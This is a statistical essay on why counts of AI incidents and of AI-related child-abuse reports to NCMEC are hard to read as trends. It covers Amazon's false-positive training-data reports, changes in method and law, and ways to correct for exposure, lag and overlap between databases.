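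Staffing also affects the counts. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes incident databases as relying on volunteers and irregular donations. If submissions double but the editors have no more time, the yearly count may hardly change. The count could then jump if a donor pays for another editor.

The OECD's biggest documented change came in November 2024, when it adopted a new procedure for identifying incidents. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD is re-annotating older cases under the new procedure, so the series combines two methods until that work is finished.

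### When the counts sped up

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The security site RockCyber cites the previous AI Index for growth of 56.4% in 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023:

| Year | Incidents | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | – | – |
| 2024 | 233 | 84 | 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | 129 | 55% |

The growth rate barely changed in 2025, although the rise looks steeper on a linear axis. The close match in growth rates is partly luck. Even if incidents occurred independently, the 95% interval for the 2025 growth rate would be about 32% to 83%. Real incidents cluster, which widens the interval, so a moderate change in the growth rate in 2025 could easily have gone undetected.

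Yearly AIID totals stayed below 100 until 2022, so an analyst would probably date the start of the steep rise to 2022 or 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but we can't infer much about the cause from the timing, because the release increased the number of people using AI, created new ways for AI to do harm, and made journalists more interested in the subject.

Stanford HAI describes both databases as showing a consistent and sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence of rising harm than it seems, because both rely heavily on news reports, and more coverage of AI would raise both counts even if harm stayed the same.

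The AIID can still serve as a rough control series for the OECD's change of method. Its growth was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, so a bend in the OECD series in late 2024 would probably reflect the new procedure. However, the OECD covers many more languages, so the AIID could miss a real increase outside the English-speaking world. The OECD's highest monthly count, 435 in January 2026, is a third above its six-month average, but one month does not establish a new trend.

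Surveys don't depend on news coverage. Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in their own organisations, and the share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

Stanford HAI interprets this as an increase in incidents, which is likely but not certain. The two groups leave out 28% of the affected organisations in 2024 and 21% in 2025. If the omitted organisations averaged more than about nine incidents each, the overall average fell.

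### Amazon and the 2025 surge in abuse reports

US companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they learn of on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC has tracked reports connected with generative AI through its reporting system, the CyberTipline, since January 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* originally listed 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. By August 2026, NCMEC had changed the 2025 figure to "more than 400,000" and had not yet given a figure for 2026.

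Amazon accounts for the difference. It scans images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and in 2025 this scanning led it to file 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley.

None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form has a single box for "Generative AI". Companies tick it for AI-generated images, but also for text prompts, known material that a user uploads to an AI tool, and material found in training data. For about six months, politicians and journalists cited the half-year total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

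To remove Amazon from the trend, we also need its earlier reports. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* dates the company's separate reporting channel, Amazon AI Services, to 2024. Pfefferkorn gives 30,759 reports from it that year. Subtracting them leaves this series:

| Year | First published | Growth | Without Amazon AI Services | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
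| 2023 | 4,700 | – | 4,700 | – |
| 2024 | 67,000 | 14-fold | 36,000 | 8-fold |
| 2025 | 1,500,000 | 22-fold | 400,000 | 11-fold |

Amazon's scanning accounts for about three quarters of the original rise from 2024 to 2025. The remaining reports still rose about 11-fold.

The comparison should exclude Amazon's reports from both years. Comparing the revised 400,000 for 2025 with the original 67,000 for 2024 gives a sixfold rise, after a 14-fold rise in 2024, so growth seems to slow. With Amazon removed from both years, growth speeds up from 8-fold in 2024 to 11-fold in 2025. This assumes that Amazon ticked the AI box on all its 2024 reports. If it ticked the box on none of them, the 2024 figure should stay at 67,000 and the slowdown is real.

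The 2023 total is also a weak baseline, because companies had no option to flag individual files as AI-generated until October of that year. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) bases its headline on a comparison of 4,700 reports with 400,000, made by the child-safety research institute Childlight. Childlight's researchers warned that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the increase.

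Half-year figures help date the first jump. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) counts 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024, which leaves about 60,000 for the second half. Even if all of Amazon's 2024 reports came in the second half, reports from everyone else more than quadrupled from the first half to the second.

### What remains without Amazon

A few companies may also dominate the reports that don't come from Amazon. According to New York Times figures cited by Pfefferkorn, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI would then have filed about 70% of the non-Amazon reports.

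NCMEC later gave a total of 440,419 for the same six months. The two companies' figures add up to 455,000, so the counts can't all use the same definition.

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, which is 69% more than the Times figure for a year earlier. The number of offenders or images didn't necessarily rise by 69%, since OpenAI can file several reports about the same user or file.

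Of the remaining 400,000 reports, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 that involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. About 200,000 others didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

In January 2026, before NCMEC published this breakdown, Pfefferkorn concluded that there were very few reports of AI-generated CSAM. That conclusion now looks too strong, although only about 7,000 reports clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed such material. Most of the 182,000 reports involved people using AI tools on existing abuse files.

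The AI box is also a poor guide to how much AI-generated material companies report. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. Companies therefore ticked the box on many reports that contained no AI-generated files and did not flag most of the AI-generated files they reported.

A change in the law can affect a count as strongly as one company's behaviour can. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 8,480 such reports from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and attributes the increase to the law. An analyst who ignored the new rule would mistake this roughly twelvefold rise in reports for a rise in the crime itself.

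### Correcting for exposure and reporting

Dividing the count by AI use gives an estimate of harm per use that doesn't correct for changes in the chance of harm being noticed. In the imaginary database, that chance rises, so recorded incidents per million uses fall by only 20%, from 0.20 in the first year to 0.16 in the second, while harm per use falls by 50%.

Finding the right measure of use is also hard. A million requests for code and a million conversations with lonely teenagers carry different risks, so a change in what people use AI for can alter the average harm per use even if no activity becomes more dangerous.

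An analyst could divide the incident count by the number of news stories about AI instead. This helps if the press is covering AI more for other reasons, but it overcorrects if the incidents themselves cause the extra coverage. A serious accident may produce thousands of stories, and dividing by them could make the year look unusually safe.

Comparing each category's share of incidents avoids the need for a measure of exposure. If extra press attention doubles the recorded count in every category, the shares stay the same. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses this approach and finds that intentionally caused incidents have made up a growing share of AIID cases each year since 2021. But deliberate misuse may have become more newsworthy relative to accidents, which would raise its share even if it happened no more often. Shares also can't show whether total harm is rising.

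Holding the set of reporters fixed removes growth that comes only from new companies joining a reporting system. It would not have solved the Amazon problem, because Amazon AI Services filed reports in both 2024 and 2025 and its sudden increase in scanning would still be counted. Leaving out each reporter in turn would have revealed the problem. Analysts can also calculate the growth in each company's reports and take the median, which one unusual company can hardly affect. Leaving out single reporters and taking the median both fail if many companies change their practices at once, and a fixed set can miss real growth on new AI services.

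Late entries cause a different bias, making the most recent year's count too low. If a database usually has 80% of a year's eventual cases by the following spring, a count of 400 that spring should grow to 500. To estimate the 80%, an analyst needs copies of the database saved in earlier years and has to assume that editors still add cases at the same speed.

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* charts reporting lag as the time from an incident to the first published story. The chart leaves out the time before editors add the case to the database, so a correction for reporting lag based on it alone would be too small.

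Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns that AIID totals for past years keep changing. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index both give 233 for 2024, which suggests that Stanford HAI did not update the older figure. That may make the growth rate fairer, because each year's total would then have been counted about the same length of time after the year ended.

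Two databases with overlapping cases can provide an estimate of how many incidents both have missed. If one has $n_1$ cases, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose 1,000 incidents reach the news in a year. One database finds 300 of them, another finds 800, and 240 appear in both. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 300 × 800 ÷ 240 = 1,000, which is the correct number of incidents in the news. If another 9,000 incidents never reach the news, neither database can find them, and the estimate omits them.

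The method also assumes that cases in one database are no more likely than other cases to appear in the second. This is probably false for the AIID and the OECD monitor, since a heavily covered incident is more likely to enter both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The overlap will also be wrong unless the analyst matches cases correctly and uses one definition of an incident.

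Checking a random sample of reports against a single definition can show what share of them are mistaken. A random sample of 500 of Amazon's 2025 reports would have contained about two confirmed cases, enough to show that nearly all the reports were mistaken. However, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had not included the suspected file or even its digital fingerprint, so NCMEC could not have done this check. Sampling reports also can't show how many real cases went unreported.

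The MIT AI Risk Repository applies one definition on a larger scale, using a language model to classify all the raw reports in the AIID. This removes differences between the labels that editors chose in different years. The method can't recover events that nobody submitted, and changing the model could create a new break unless the researchers also reclassify the old cases.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, has analysts check each image against the legal definition. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, so the annual rate was about 2.8 times as high. Unreviewed false matches can't inflate this count as they did Amazon's, but more analysts or more searching could.

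Children's own reports provide a partial check on that explanation. Report Remove, a British service that helps children block intimate images of themselves, had already received 420 reports of suspected fakes in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. More searching by IWF analysts could not explain this increase, though greater awareness of the service could explain some of it.
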